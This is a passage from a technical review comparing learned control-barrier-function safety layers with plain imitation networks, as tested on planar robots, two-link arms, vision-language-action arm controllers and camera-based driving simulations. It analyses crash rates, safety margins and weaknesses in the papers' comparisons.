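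These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The closed form in Xiao and colleagues' ICML version should give the same commands for a single obstacle, but newly trained networks could produce somewhat different margins.

### Three obstacles and slack variables

*PoSafeNet* reports a harder version of the test, in which the same kind of robot has to reach a fixed goal past three round obstacles. Wong and colleagues trained the controllers on 184 expert trajectories (66,420 state-command pairs). They tested them on 24 other episodes, repeated with different noise to make 100 runs.

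Because the barrier conditions for three obstacles can conflict, Wong and colleagues tested the older safety layers both with and without slack variables, which allow violations at a price. A common form is

minimise ½|u − û|² + ½(w₁δ₁² + … + wₘδₘ²)

subject to Aⱼu ≥ cⱼ − δⱼ and δⱼ ≥ 0 for every j

where û is the proposed command, δⱼ is the amount by which the program misses constraint j, and the weights wⱼ set the price of each violation. Take the car that has to brake at 3 or more for an obstacle but at 1 or less for the traffic behind it. If both weights are equal and very large, the car brakes at 2 and violates both rules by 1. If the obstacle's weight is nine times the other, the car brakes at 2.8, which is still too little.

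With this form of penalty, the program relaxes the safety constraint slightly even when it could meet it in full. Suppose a vehicle has to brake at 2, its network proposes 0, and the penalty weight is 1,000. The program then brakes at 1.998, because adding the last 0.002 would increase the term for departing from the proposal by more than it would reduce the penalty. A higher weight shrinks this shortfall but can make the program harder to solve numerically.

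In the table, "runs with a command" is the share of runs in which the safety layer's program stayed solvable. The imitation network and PoSafeNet have no such program, so they always output a command.

| Controller | Runs with a command | Safety margin | Imitation error | Average final distance to goal | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitation network | 100% | −81.00 | 572 | 26.6 | 0.03 s |
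| DFB, no slack | 78% | −80.78 | 0.085 | 19.4 | 5.5 s |
| DFB, slack | 100% | 0.14 | 0.025 | 15.4 | 6.6 s |
| BarrierNet, no slack | 44% | −43.99 | 0.020 | 7.8 | 7.1 s |
| BarrierNet, slack | 83% | −0.00002 | 0.033 | 14.1 | 7.5 s |
| ABNet, no slack | 35% | −61.28 | 0.095 | 13.1 | 36.4 s |
| PoSafeNet, averaging heads | 100% | 1.63 | 0.029 | 12.4 | 1.5 s |
| PoSafeNet, selecting one head | 100% | 0.00 | 0.020 | 11.0 | 0.3 s |

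The imitation network again did worst. Its margin of −81.00 is what a robot would get by driving through the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 9. Its average error of 572 is of limited use because the variance is 12.6 million. Two or three runs in which the robot went far off course would be enough to produce both numbers.

Without slack, the quadratic-program layers were not much safer in their worst runs. These negative margins show that a controller without a fallback can't rely on the proof. They don't show that a layer ever returned an unsafe command, because Wong and colleagues don't report which command the robot executed after the solver failed. The expert's commands also came from a quadratic program with all three constraints, so a solution existed along the expert's paths. The conflicts between constraints must therefore come from the learned or fixed gains, or from states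 that the expert did not visit.

ABNet needs a solution from each of its five heads. If each head had failed as often as BarrierNet, and independently of the others, only 0.44⁵, or 1.6%, of the runs would have stayed solvable. In fact 35% did, which suggests that the heads tend to fail in the same runs and that adding heads therefore provides little protection against a failed head.

Adding slack helped some controllers more than others. DFB with slack produced a command in every run and never entered an obstacle. BarrierNet with slack had a negative margin, but for an obstacle with a radius of 9 metres this is only about a thousandth of a millimetre. More seriously, 17% of its runs still failed. These failures were probably numerical if every constraint had its own slack variable, because the program would then always have had a solution. ABNet with slack did not converge in training, so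 Wong and colleagues report no results for it.

PoSafeNet and DFB with slack were both safe, but PoSafeNet finished closer to the goal and ran 4 to 24 times faster, depending on how it combined its heads. It also stayed closer to the obstacles over the whole run, with an average barrier value of 37.2 with averaging and 31.6 with selection, compared with 44.7 for DFB. (These averages include every moment of each run, so they aren't comparable with the conservativeness values in the ABNet test.) Wong and colleagues don't report how many runs reached the goal. BarrierNet without slack finished closest on average and narrowly had the lowest error, 0.0196 against 0.0203 for PoSafeNet with selection, but it failed in 56% of its runs.

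The running times largely reflect how many programs or projections each design computes. ABNet with five heads took about five times as long as BarrierNet, and averaging PoSafeNet's six heads took about five and a half times as long as using one. If a run has about 360 steps, like the expert's trajectories, ABNet needed roughly 100 milliseconds per command, while PoSafeNet with selection needed less than 1 millisecond. The plain imitation network needed less than 0.1 milliseconds, and even the fastest safety layer made the controller about ten times slower.

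### What the imitation networks did not know

The imitation networks in both papers receive the robot's state and goal, but not the position or size of the obstacles, so they have to learn from the demonstrations which areas to avoid. In the BarrierNet test, the plain network did not respond to the larger obstacle because its input had not changed. The safety layer, by contrast, contains each obstacle's centre and radius as well as the exact equations of motion. A fairer imitation baseline would receive the radius as an input and learn from demonstrations with obstacles of several sizes. It would still not guarantee obstacle avoidance, but it might collide much less often.

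The imitation networks were also not penalised during training for entering an obstacle. The tests therefore compare a controller that has the barrier with one trained without any information about it, and they leave out simpler ways of using the same knowledge, such as a training penalty.

The choice of expert also favours the safety layers. In both planar tests, the expert is a quadratic program with barrier conditions. A BarrierNet that learns the right reference command and gains can reproduce this expert exactly, whereas a plain network has to approximate the sharp change in the command when a constraint becomes active. This advantage might disappear with a human expert. In the three-obstacle test, the same choice puts PoSafeNet at a disadvantage, because it applies its projections one after another, which doesn't always give the quadratic program's answer.

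There is also reason to doubt the results for DFB, because the expert that produced the demonstrations is a standard barrier-based program with fixed gains, like DFB. With the expert's gains, DFB could in principle have copied the expert's path, so its wide detours result from using different gains and don't show that fixed gains can't work here. If DFB's gains were poorly chosen, these tests exaggerate the benefit of learning them.

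The deep ensemble also looks like a weak baseline. The squared error of an ensemble's averaged output can't exceed the average squared error of its members. The ensemble's error was 0.080, so if Xiao and colleagues scored all controllers on the same data, its members had an average error of at least 0.080, more than ten times that of the single imitation network. The ensemble's margin of −35.1 probably reflects badly trained members more than any danger inherent in ensembles.

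Wei Xiao and Daniela Rus co-wrote all three papers, so none of the comparisons is independent. This is less of a concern for the ABNet results in *PoSafeNet*, since two of ABNet's inventors helped produce them. But *PoSafeNet* ran ABNet with the old quadratic-program solver, not with the closed form and the workarounds for more than two constraints in the official ABNet code. Someone using ABNet with three obstacles would probably choose one of those workarounds, which could greatly change both the failure rate and the running time.

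### Noisy input or noisy state?

For the planar robot, the network's input is the state itself, so the noise could enter the controller in two ways. The network might receive the noisy state while the safety layer receives the true one, which leaves the barrier condition correct. Or both might receive the noisy state, which would make keeping the robot safe much harder.

Xiao and colleagues don't say whether the barrier layer they tested received the true state, though they list the need for an accurate state among ABNet's limitations. The official BarrierNet code shows this only for the driving demonstration, where the layer uses a state that a separate network estimates from the camera image, or the simulator's true state if that network is missing. In the planar robot tests with a radius of 6 metres, BarrierNet's closest approach varied by only about 10 centimetres (one standard deviation)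 between runs. Noise of 10% would shift a coordinate by up to 2 metres for a robot 20 metres from the origin of the map. The small variation is therefore consistent with a layer that received the true state, although errors that average out over many steps could also produce it.

The kind of noise used in *PoSafeNet* is unclear. Wong and colleagues call it observation noise in the main text, but in the appendix they scale it to the size of the control input, which could mean that they added it to the commands. If they added it after the safety layer, the robot would no longer execute the command that the layer had checked.

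The margin of 0.00 for PoSafeNet with selection makes this unlikely. Wong and colleagues round only values below 10⁻¹¹ to zero, and a robot driving past an obstacle would almost never get that close to its edge without crossing it. A robot that drives straight at the obstacle and slows to a halt in front of it would get that close, because its barrier value shrinks exponentially. But this requires the layer to know the robot's position almost perfectly and the robot to execute the layer's commands unchanged. The best explanation is that the layer received the true state, and that in at least one of the "safe" runs the robot got stuck at an obstacle and never reached the goal.

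## How do they compare on robot manipulation?

On a simulated two-link arm, every network that only imitated its expert drove the arm's tip into an obstacle in its worst run. Safety layers prevented this in the ABNet experiments, but most of them failed when Wong and colleagues added joint limits to the same kind of arm. In large models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions, barrier methods raise the share of collision-free runs from about 20% to between 69% and 91%.

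### One obstacle and the tip of an arm

The arm in the ABNet preprint has two links that move in a plane. Its state consists of the links' angles, θ₁ and θ₂, and their angular speeds. The command sets their angular accelerations, u₁ and u₂, so this arm isn't passively safe and must start braking in time. The barrier function covers only the tip:

b = (l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos θ₂ − x₀)² + (l₁ sin θ₁ + l₂ sin θ₂ − y₀)² − R²

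Here l₁ and l₂ are the lengths of the links, (x₀, y₀) is the obstacle's centre and R is its radius.

Xiao and colleagues trained the same nine controllers as for the planar robot, this time on 1,000 expert trajectories of about 350 points each. They tested each controller in 100 runs, again with 10% noise on the input.

| Controller | Safety margin | Conservativeness | Imitation error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
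| Single imitation network | −11.03 | −1.08 | 3.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −11.83 | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| Deep ensemble | −11.38 | −0.96 | 1.3 |
| DFB | 2.91 | 6.02 | 8.7 |
| BarrierNet | 0.15 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| BarrierNet-UP | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| ABNet, 10 heads trained separately | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| ABNet, 10 heads trained together | 0.04 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| ABNet, 100 heads trained together | 0.05 | 0.12 | 1.1 |

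The dropout controller's conservativeness is positive, although its worst run was the worst of any controller. The averages and standard deviations for the other two imitation controllers imply that at least 12 runs of the single network and 21 of the ensemble entered the obstacle.

The positive margins are very small. Since b can't fall below −R², dropout's margin means that R² is at least 11.83, which puts an upper limit on the distances. If the obstacle had a radius of 10 centimetres, the tip would have come within about 0.2 millimetres of its edge with the 100-head ABNet, 0.6 with BarrierNet and 12 with DFB. On a real arm, an ordinary depth camera would misplace the obstacle by more than 0.6 millimetres.

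The barrier also covers only the tip of the arm. Suppose both links are 1 metre long and the arm is stretched out straight, with an obstacle of radius 0.2 metres centred 1.5 metres from the base. The tip is 0.5 metres from the obstacle's centre, so b is 0.21 and the state counts as safe, but the second link runs through the obstacle. Xiao and colleagues write that in their setting, keeping the tip clear also keeps the links clear. That can be true of a particular layout, but the barrier function doesn't ensure it.

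### Joint limits ranked above the obstacle

Wong and colleagues used the same equations of motion and the same barrier for the tip, then added limits on how far the arm may bend. The angle between the links, φ = θ₂ − θ₁, has to stay between φ_min and φ_max. Its second derivative is u₂ − u₁, so each limit gives a high-order barrier condition:

u₂ − u₁ ≥ −(k₁ + k₂)dφ/dt − k₁k₂(φ − φ_min)

u₂ − u₁ ≤ −(k₁ + k₂)dφ/dt + k₁k₂(φ_max − φ)

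If both limits use the same gains, the upper bound exceeds the lower one by k₁k₂(φ_max − φ_min), which is always positive, so some command satisfies both. PoSafeNet can learn different gains for the two limits, and then the bounds can cross when the joint moves fast, leaving no command that satisfies both.

Both joint limits rank above obstacle avoidance, because Wong and colleagues consider breaking a joint limit unacceptable even when the tip would otherwise enter the obstacle. PoSafeNet therefore corrects the command for the obstacle first and for the joint limits afterwards. The training set had 160 trajectories from an expert that avoided the obstacle but ignored the joint limits. In the 100 test runs, which were based on 20 other trajectories, the arm had to follow a reference path.

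| Controller | Runs with a command | Worst obstacle margin | Largest joint-limit violation | Average final distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitation network | 100% | −12.04 | 0.198 | 0.70 |
| DFB, no slack | 100% | −14.99 | 0.326 | 2.53 |
| DFB, slack | 100% | −14.84 | 0.00005 | 2.29 |
| BarrierNet, no slack | 100% | −9.63 | 0.251 | 0.67 |
| BarrierNet, slack | 100% | −4.07 | 0 | 0.41 |
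| ABNet, no slack | 76% | −14.35 | 0.838 | undefined |
| ABNet, slack | 84% | 31.03 | 0.837 | 9.48 |
| PoSafeNet, averaging heads | 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.36 |
| PoSafeNet, selecting one head | 100% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.53 |

Only PoSafeNet kept both the arm within its joint limits and the tip out of the obstacle. Its proof covers the joint limits but not the obstacle, because the last corrections can undo the one for the obstacle. The positive obstacle margins are therefore an experimental result, and they are as small as ABNet's in the earlier test.

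ABNet with slack had the best obstacle margin, 31.03, but only because it didn't carry out the task. Its arm ended far from the goal and broke the joint limits. Without slack, ABNet's average squared error relative to the reference path was about 10¹¹⁶. The tip of an arm can't move further than its links reach, so an error this large means that the computation broke down.

### Why the same layers did so differently

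BarrierNet's worst margin was 0.15 in one paper and −9.63 in the other, but the tests differed in several ways. Wong and colleagues trained on about 61,000 points, compared with roughly 350,000 in the ABNet test. Their expert ignored the joint limits, so the safety layer may have had to reject some of its commands, and imitating those commands could distort the learned gains. They also gave ABNet 5 heads instead of 10 or 100.

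Poorer training alone can't explain the collisions, because the safety proof doesn't depend on how well the controller was trained, and BarrierNet's program had a solution in every run. Some assumption of the proof must therefore have failed. The noise may have changed the commands after the layer had checked them, the arm may have started too fast for the protected set, or the gains may have changed between time steps. The solver may also have returned inaccurate answers that still counted as solutions.

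PoSafeNet had no violations when Wong and colleagues tested it under the same noise and from the same starting states. Unlike BarrierNet, it keeps its gains fixed during a run and computes its corrections with an exact formula. Changing gains and inaccurate solutions are therefore the more likely causes of BarrierNet's violations, though only a test that varies one of them at a time could settle it.

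### A barrier filter for vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" and outputs commands for a robot arm. These models are end-to-end imitation controllers on a much larger scale. OpenVLA, for example, has 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 demonstrations. Most of the barrier tests use π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that outputs a short sequence of actions at a time.

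Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a barrier filter called AEGIS to π0.5 without retraining it. (They call it a layer, but no training passes through it.) AEGIS first has to find out where the obstacle is:

1. A separate vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the camera image and names the one object that the robot is most likely to hit, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector, GroundingDINO, draws a box around that object in the image.
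3. Two depth cameras turn the contents of the box into points in space. AEGIS discards stray points and encloses the rest in the smallest possible ellipsoid.

A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. AEGIS places a plane against this ellipsoid, on the side facing the obstacle. The barrier function is the distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid, and the plane can roll around the gripper to keep this distance as large as possible. The usual quadratic program then corrects the command from π0.5.

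The command sets the gripper's velocity, and the gain is 10 per second. The gripper may approach the obstacle at up to 20 centimetres per second when it is 2 centimetres away, and at up to 5 centimetres per second when it is 5 millimetres away. With a fixed obstacle, the gripper is passively safe, so the program always has a solution. Solving it takes 0.36 milliseconds.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues created SafeLIBERO by adding obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version is run 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs. A collision doesn't end a run, so a robot can knock something over and still complete its task.

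On its own, π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs and completed its task in 57.8%. With AEGIS, these figures rose to 68.9% and 67.5%. When the gripper could move but not turn, collision-free runs rose from 18.7% to 77.9%, and completed tasks from 50.9% to 68.1%. Avoiding obstacles often helps complete the task, because a fallen obstacle can block the target object.

The exception was long tasks with several steps, where AEGIS reduced success from 54.3% to 46.3% when the gripper could also turn. Hu and colleagues explain that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the demonstrations, such as unusually high above the table, where π0.5 behaves erratically. This is another example of covariate shift, caused in this case by the safety correction.

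### Moving obstacles

AEGIS locates obstacles too slowly to repeat the process at every control step, so its information becomes outdated if an obstacle moves. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, track all movable objects and treat each as an obstacle except the one the robot is reaching for. They identify this target from one of π0.5's attention heads. An attention head (unrelated to the heads of ABNet) computes how strongly the model draws on each part of the image, and this one concentrates on the object the gripper is approaching. If no object stands out clearly, the filter treats them all as obstacles.

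Park and colleagues compared their attention-guided filter with a simpler one that received the obstacle's exact position at the start of each run and never updated it. With fixed obstacles, the simpler filter had collisions in 21% of runs, compared with 27% for the attention-guided filter. With obstacles that moved for 1.5 seconds, the simpler filter's collision rate rose to 71%, while the attention-guided filter's stayed at 27%. Tracking and filtering take 49.3 milliseconds per step, just under the 50 available.

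The attention-guided filter solves a quadratic program with one constraint per obstacle and triggers an emergency stop if there is no solution. Park and colleagues call its barrier a "practical safety margin rather than a formal collision-free certificate". This understates the barrier in one respect, because a positive value proves that a plane separates the two ellipsoids at that moment. But the program uses a linear approximation of how the value will change over the next step, so it can't guarantee that the value stays positive. An emergency stop also doesn't protect the arm from an obstacle moving towards it.

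### Correcting the plan while the model forms it

A filter that corrects one command at a time may react late and force a sharp detour. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, correct the whole sequence of actions while π0.5 is still generating it. The model uses flow matching, which starts with random numbers for the next ten actions and turns them into a usable sequence in ten rounds. After each round, their method predicts the gripper's path and checks that

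Bⱼ ≥ 0.1Bⱼ₋₁

where Bⱼ is the predicted gap to the obstacle after action j, minus a safety margin of 1 centimetre. If the path fails the check, an optimiser looks for the smallest change that fixes it, and the model refines the changed sequence in the next round.

This method avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs and had a success rate of 81.6%. English and colleagues compare these figures with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS, which match those Hu and colleagues reported for a gripper that can't turn. On the long tasks, its success rate was 76.8%, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS. This supports the idea that the model handles corrections better when it can still adapt to them.

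However, the comparison favours the newer method, which received the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them in camera images. The newer method also seems to have had more time. Hu and colleagues stopped the shorter tasks after 300 steps, but English and colleagues' runs averaged 484 steps on one of these tasks. Some of the newer method's extra successes may therefore come from runs that AEGIS had no time to finish.

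Most of the corrections influence the sequence but don't guarantee that it meets the conditions, because the model's next round can partly undo them. In the published algorithm, the last correction comes after the model's final round, so the finished sequence meets the conditions if the optimiser finds a solution. But the conditions are nonlinear, so the optimiser may fail, and the algorithm has no fallback.

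The formula also tends to overstate the gap, because it measures from the point where a straight line between the two centres leaves the gripper's ellipsoid, which is usually not the point closest to the obstacle. If the obstacle's centre is offset by 12 centimetres along each of the gripper's 6-centimetre and 12-centimetre half-axes, the error is about 9 millimetres, almost the whole safety margin.

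### Protecting the whole arm

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extended the barrier to the whole arm and to any object it holds. Their barrier function comes from a map of the occupied space around the robot. A computer solves Poisson's equation on this map, which gives a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle surface and positive in the free space between them. (The solution resembles the height of an inflated membrane that is held down along the obstacles.)

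The quadratic program then enforces a barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm's surface. The map enlarges every obstacle by the distance between neighbouring points to cover the gaps between them. When the gripper closes on an object, the program adds points around the object too. Only the requirement to follow π0.5's planned path has a slack variable, so if the path conflicts with the barrier condition, the robot leaves the path, even if the task fails as a result.

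Wilkinson and colleagues ran their own comparison on SafeLIBERO and gave AEGIS the correct name of the obstacle in each run.

| Controller | Without a collision | Task completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Whole arm, without the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| Whole arm and held object | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

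The full version had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed fewer tasks, and the share of tasks completed without a collision was about the same. Failures often occurred when π0.5 kept reaching for something the filter prevented it from touching. On the tasks that varied the target object, the success rate fell from 49.5% without a filter to 39.0% with one.

### Why collisions remain

AEGIS, the attention-guided filter and the whole-arm filter all constrain the command strictly, except that the attention-guided filter uses a linear approximation. Their collisions happen mainly because the geometry in the program doesn't match the real scene.

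AEGIS's safety theorem assumes that the ellipsoid encloses the entire obstacle, but AEGIS discards the 20% of points furthest from the centre to remove stray ones. If the obstacle is a thin rod 20 centimetres long, with points spread evenly along it, this cuts 2 centimetres off each end. Hu and colleagues also blame collisions on objects that the vision-language model misidentifies. But AEGIS still had collisions in 27% of the runs in which Wilkinson and colleagues supplied the correct name, so misidentification can't be the main cause.

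Collisions involving the held object are a larger problem. Protecting the whole arm but not the held object made 76.7% of runs collision-free, only slightly more than AEGIS, which protects just the gripper. Protecting the held object as well raised this to 91.2%. In SafeLIBERO, protecting the held object matters much more than protecting the upper arm, though a benchmark with obstacles beside the elbow might give a different result.

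Wilkinson and colleagues trace the last 8.8% to obstacles that no camera observed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the way the simulator computes contact. It uses simplified shapes that can extend beyond the visible objects. The arm can therefore hit one of these shapes while still visibly clear of the object, and the impact can knock the arm off course into a real collision.

All these percentages come from simulation. Hu and colleagues also tested AEGIS on a real arm in two tasks. They report that it avoided obstacles that π0.5 hit, but they give no success or collision rates. Wilkinson and colleagues trained π0.5 on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl. With their filter, a real arm completed the task in a cluttered scene without a collision. In another trial, it completed the task twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. These trials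 show that the filter can run fast enough on a real robot, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

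## How do the two kinds of controller compare when driving from camera images?

In three simulated driving tests by largely the same researchers, the end-to-end imitation network crashed in 53%, 6% and 85% of runs. BarrierNet's crash rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which constraints its layer contained and how it learned the car's position. ABNet never crashed when avoiding the obstacle was its only constraint, but it crashed in 75% of runs when it also had to stay in its lane.

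### A simulator made from recorded drives

All three tests use VISTA, a simulator that redraws real camera recordings from new viewpoints. *VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains the method. If the simulated car drifts half a metre to the left of the real car's recorded path, VISTA calculates the new position with a model of the car's motion and finds the recorded frame closest to that position. It then projects the frame into a three-dimensional scene and draws the scene as the camera would see it from the new position. The images look realistic because they come from a real road, but the simulated car has to stay near the recorded path.

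The simulator reduces covariate shift because the car can start off-centre or at an angle, and an expert controller that reads the exact state provides the correct command. Amini and colleagues found that training on these examples made the networks much better at recovering from bad positions.

They also found that recordings alone were not enough to train a network that uses event cameras. These cameras record only changes in brightness, so their output depends on how the car is already turning. A network can match the recorded commands by reading the current turn from the image, without using the road. It looks accurate on recordings but fails as soon as it drives. They solved this by making the simulated car turn at random before asking the expert for the right command.

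For obstacle avoidance, the researchers added parked cars of various types and colours to about two hours of real driving. The expert is a model predictive controller that is given the exact state and plans 20 time steps ahead. It sets how fast the acceleration and steering rate change, so the commands that the networks learn to copy vary smoothly. The resulting dataset has about 400,000 pairs of images and commands.

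### From an image to a barrier condition

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, were the first to use BarrierNet for this task. They describe the car's position by its distance s along the centre line of the lane and its sideways offset d from that line. The barrier function keeps the car out of a disc with its centre at (s₀, d₀):

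b = (s − s₀)² + (d − d₀)² − R²

Because the coordinates follow the road, the same formula works on curves. The commands are the steering rate and the acceleration, which affect b only through its second derivative, so the layer uses a high-order CBF with two gains.

The disc is much larger than a parked car. In the later ABNet test, b fell as low as −60.6, so R must have been at least 7.8 metres. On an ordinary road, a disc that size centred in the lane would leave a car almost no room to pass. The 2022 design therefore moves the centre sideways, so the disc still covers the obstacle but only its edge reaches into the lane. The ABNet preprint gives the obstacle's own position as the centre, but its cars passed the obstacle with b above zero, so that test almost certainly used a shifted disc too. A car can enter a shifted disc without touching the obstacle, so a negative safety margin doesn't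 always mean a crash.

The barrier condition also needs the state, which a camera does not measure directly. In the 2022 design, the network estimates six numbers from the image: the car's speed, steering angle, sideways offset and heading error, and the obstacle's distance and sideways offset. Training penalises errors in each of these as well as in the final commands. The reference command comes from changes in the estimated speed and steering angle over time.

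The accuracy of these state estimates mattered as much as the barrier. The car crashed in 53% of runs without a barrier, 28% with a barrier and estimated states, and 3% with a barrier and the simulator's true states. Large errors in the obstacle's sideways offset were the most harmful, because they can make the obstacle appear to be on the wrong side of the car.

Other researchers have since worked on this step. *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports camera-based filters that were competitive with filters given the true state. *VISION-SLS* (2026) measures how large the estimation errors can be in different states and plans with a matching margin. In a simulation where an almost opaque patch hid part of the scene from an overhead camera, its car met every constraint, while a controller without the margin did not.

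### The ABNet test

In the ABNet preprint, Xiao and colleagues ran each controller 100 times, with the parked car 0.1 to 1.5 metres to one side of the lane's centre. Cars 1.9 metres wide collide if their centres pass within 1.9 metres of each other, so a car that kept to the lane's centre would have crashed every time. The researchers then repeated the test with random noise added to the images, at 50% of the image values.

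ABNet had three versions. In the first, all ten heads received the full image. In the second, the ten heads received different parts of it. The third combined the first two into a model with 20 heads.

| Controller | Crashed | Passed the obstacle | Crashed, with noise | Passed, with noise | Safety margin, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitation network | 6% | 94% | 31% | 69% | −60.3 |
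| Monte Carlo dropout | 8% | 92% | 28% | 72% | −60.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 9% | 91% | 27% | 73% | −60.6 |
| DFB | 4% | 39% | 1% | 37% | −18.1 |
| BarrierNet | 3% | 33% | 23% | 37% | −16.7 |
| BarrierNet-UP | 2% | 35% | 24% | 39% | −23.3 |
| ABNet, full image | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.5 |
| ABNet, parts of the image | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4.2 |
| ABNet, both combined | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 2.2 |

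ABNet's result is hard to put down to luck, since its three versions had no crashes in 600 runs. BarrierNet's advantage over plain imitation is much less certain. Without noise it amounts to three crashes in 100 runs, which could easily be chance, and BarrierNet got past the obstacle only a third as often. In 64 of its runs the car neither crashed nor passed. Among the other 36 runs, 3 ended in a crash, or 8%, compared with 6% for the imitation network. With noise, the same calculation gives 38% for BarrierNet and 31% for the imitation network. (The runs in which BarrierNet stopped may have been the hardest ones, so this comparison is a rough one.)

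### Braking instead of steering

DFB and BarrierNet passed so rarely because they braked hard in front of the obstacle and got stuck there. The barrier condition allows this. On a straight road, with the car pointing straight ahead and its centre of gravity midway between the axles, the part of the condition that depends on the command is

2(s − s₀)a + (d − d₀)vω

where a is the acceleration, ω the steering rate and v the speed. At 10 metres per second and 20 metres before the disc's centre, this is −40a + 10(d − d₀)ω. If the centre is straight ahead, the steering term is zero and only braking helps. If the centre is 6 metres to one side, the steering term has a coefficient of 60, so turning away from the disc helps as well.

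Shifting the disc therefore makes steering possible, but the layer still allows braking. The learned reference command and cost matrix determine how much the car does of each. ABNet learned to steer out and back, while BarrierNet learned mostly to slow down. Xiao and colleagues don't explain why training led to such different behavior. Covariate shift may be part of the reason, since the expert drives past the obstacle, so the data contain few examples of a car almost stopped in front of it.

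### Crashes despite a safety proof

DFB and BarrierNet both crashed despite their safety proofs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the crashes to poorly chosen gains, which let the barrier function fall below zero between control steps. Such violations were common. BarrierNet's lowest barrier value in each run averaged −4.9, with a standard deviation of 4.8, which implies that the car entered the disc in at least 51 of the 100 runs. Most of these runs ended without a crash because the disc is much larger than the parked car.

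The test with noise suggests a further cause. Noise raised BarrierNet's crash rate from 3% to 23%, while DFB's fell from 4% to 1%. DFB's gains are fixed, but BarrierNet's depend on the image, so noise makes them jump from one step to the next. A sudden drop in the first gain can invalidate the proof, as in the braking vehicle example. ABNet's first gain also depends on the image, so the same could happen to ABNet, although it didn't in these runs.

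DFB's result also suggests that the layers did not have to estimate the car's position from the noisy images. If they had, DFB should have crashed more often with noise, and ABNet's safety margin should have shrunk. Instead, the margin of the ABNet version that reads the full image rose from 1.5 to 4.3. Xiao and colleagues' published driving code can use the simulator's true state instead of an estimate, and BarrierNet's 3% crash rate matches the 2022 result with true states. The layers in the ABNet test probably received the true state too. In that case, the barrier controllers were given the obstacle's exact position, while the imitation networks had to infer it from a 45-by-155-pixel image with heavy noise.

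### A second test with different results

Wong and colleagues trained the same kinds of controller on a dataset described in the same way, with the same image size and network design. They also added a barrier function for each edge of the lane, and tested the older safety layers with and without these functions. The table gives the results of 100 runs per controller, with the lane margin assumed to be in metres.

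| Controller | Crashed | Safety margin | Furthest outside the lane | Time outside the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitation network | 85% | −33.6 | 1.9 m | 2% |
| DFB, with lane constraint | 0% | 12.4 | 2.6 m | 38% |
| DFB, without | 0% | 13.1 | 2.8 m | 38% |
| BarrierNet, with lane constraint | 100% | −44.9 | never outside | 0% |
| BarrierNet, without | 0% | −0.2 | 4.2 m | 29% |
| ABNet, with lane constraint | 75% | −46.2 | 0.03 m | 7% |
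| ABNet, without | 0% | 5.7 | 2.2 m | 31% |
| PoSafeNet, averaging heads | 0% | 1.2 | 0.9 m | 20% |
| PoSafeNet, selecting one head | 0% | 2.7 | 0.6 m | 37% |

Every controller that avoided all collisions left its lane for at least a fifth of the time, so getting past these obstacles seems to require leaving the lane. BarrierNet with the lane constraint never left its lane, but it hardly turned and hit an obstacle in every run. A conflict between the lane and obstacle constraints can't fully explain these collisions, because a car that stops in its lane satisfies both. The quadratic program may often have had no solution, as in the test with three round obstacles, but Wong and colleagues don't report how often this happened or which command the car then executed.

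PoSafeNet, which ranks the obstacle above the lane edges, had no crashes, but neither did any of the older layers without a lane constraint, and DFB kept the largest safety margin. PoSafeNet's advantage was that it left the lane by less than a metre, while those older layers left it by 2.2 to 4.2 metres. Its smaller lane departure seems to depend on having several heads, since a version with one fixed sequence of projections also had no crashes but strayed up to 6.15 metres outside the lane.

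Wong and colleagues call PoSafeNet's driving guarantee empirical. The two lane edges push the car in opposite directions, which breaks the simple geometric condition for unranked constraints. That alone is harmless if some command satisfies both edges, because correcting for one edge then never violates the other. The layer corrects for the obstacle last, so the guarantee against hitting a single obstacle depends more on whether the layer has the right state and updates its command often enough.

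### Why the two tests disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two papers define a pass. The ABNet preprint requires the car to get past the obstacle, while Wong and colleagues count every run without a collision, even if the car stops and stays there. By their definition, the passing rates in the ABNet preprint would be 97% instead of 33% for BarrierNet and 96% for DFB, close to the 100% Wong and colleagues found for both without the lane constraint. ABNet without the lane constraint had no crashes in either test. The results for the barrier controllers therefore mostly agree until the lane constraint is added, and the ABNet preprint didn't test the controllers with that constraint.

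The imitation network's crash rates, 6% and 85%, are much harder to reconcile. Wong and colleagues say in their appendix that each run had two obstacles, the first 20 to 30 metres ahead and the second 30 to 40 metres beyond it. The ABNet preprint appears to use only one. If collisions with the two obstacles are independent, the second obstacle doesn't explain the gap, because a network that hits a single obstacle 6% of the time should hit at least one of two in about 12% of runs. To crash in 85% of runs, it would have to hit each obstacle about 61% of the time.

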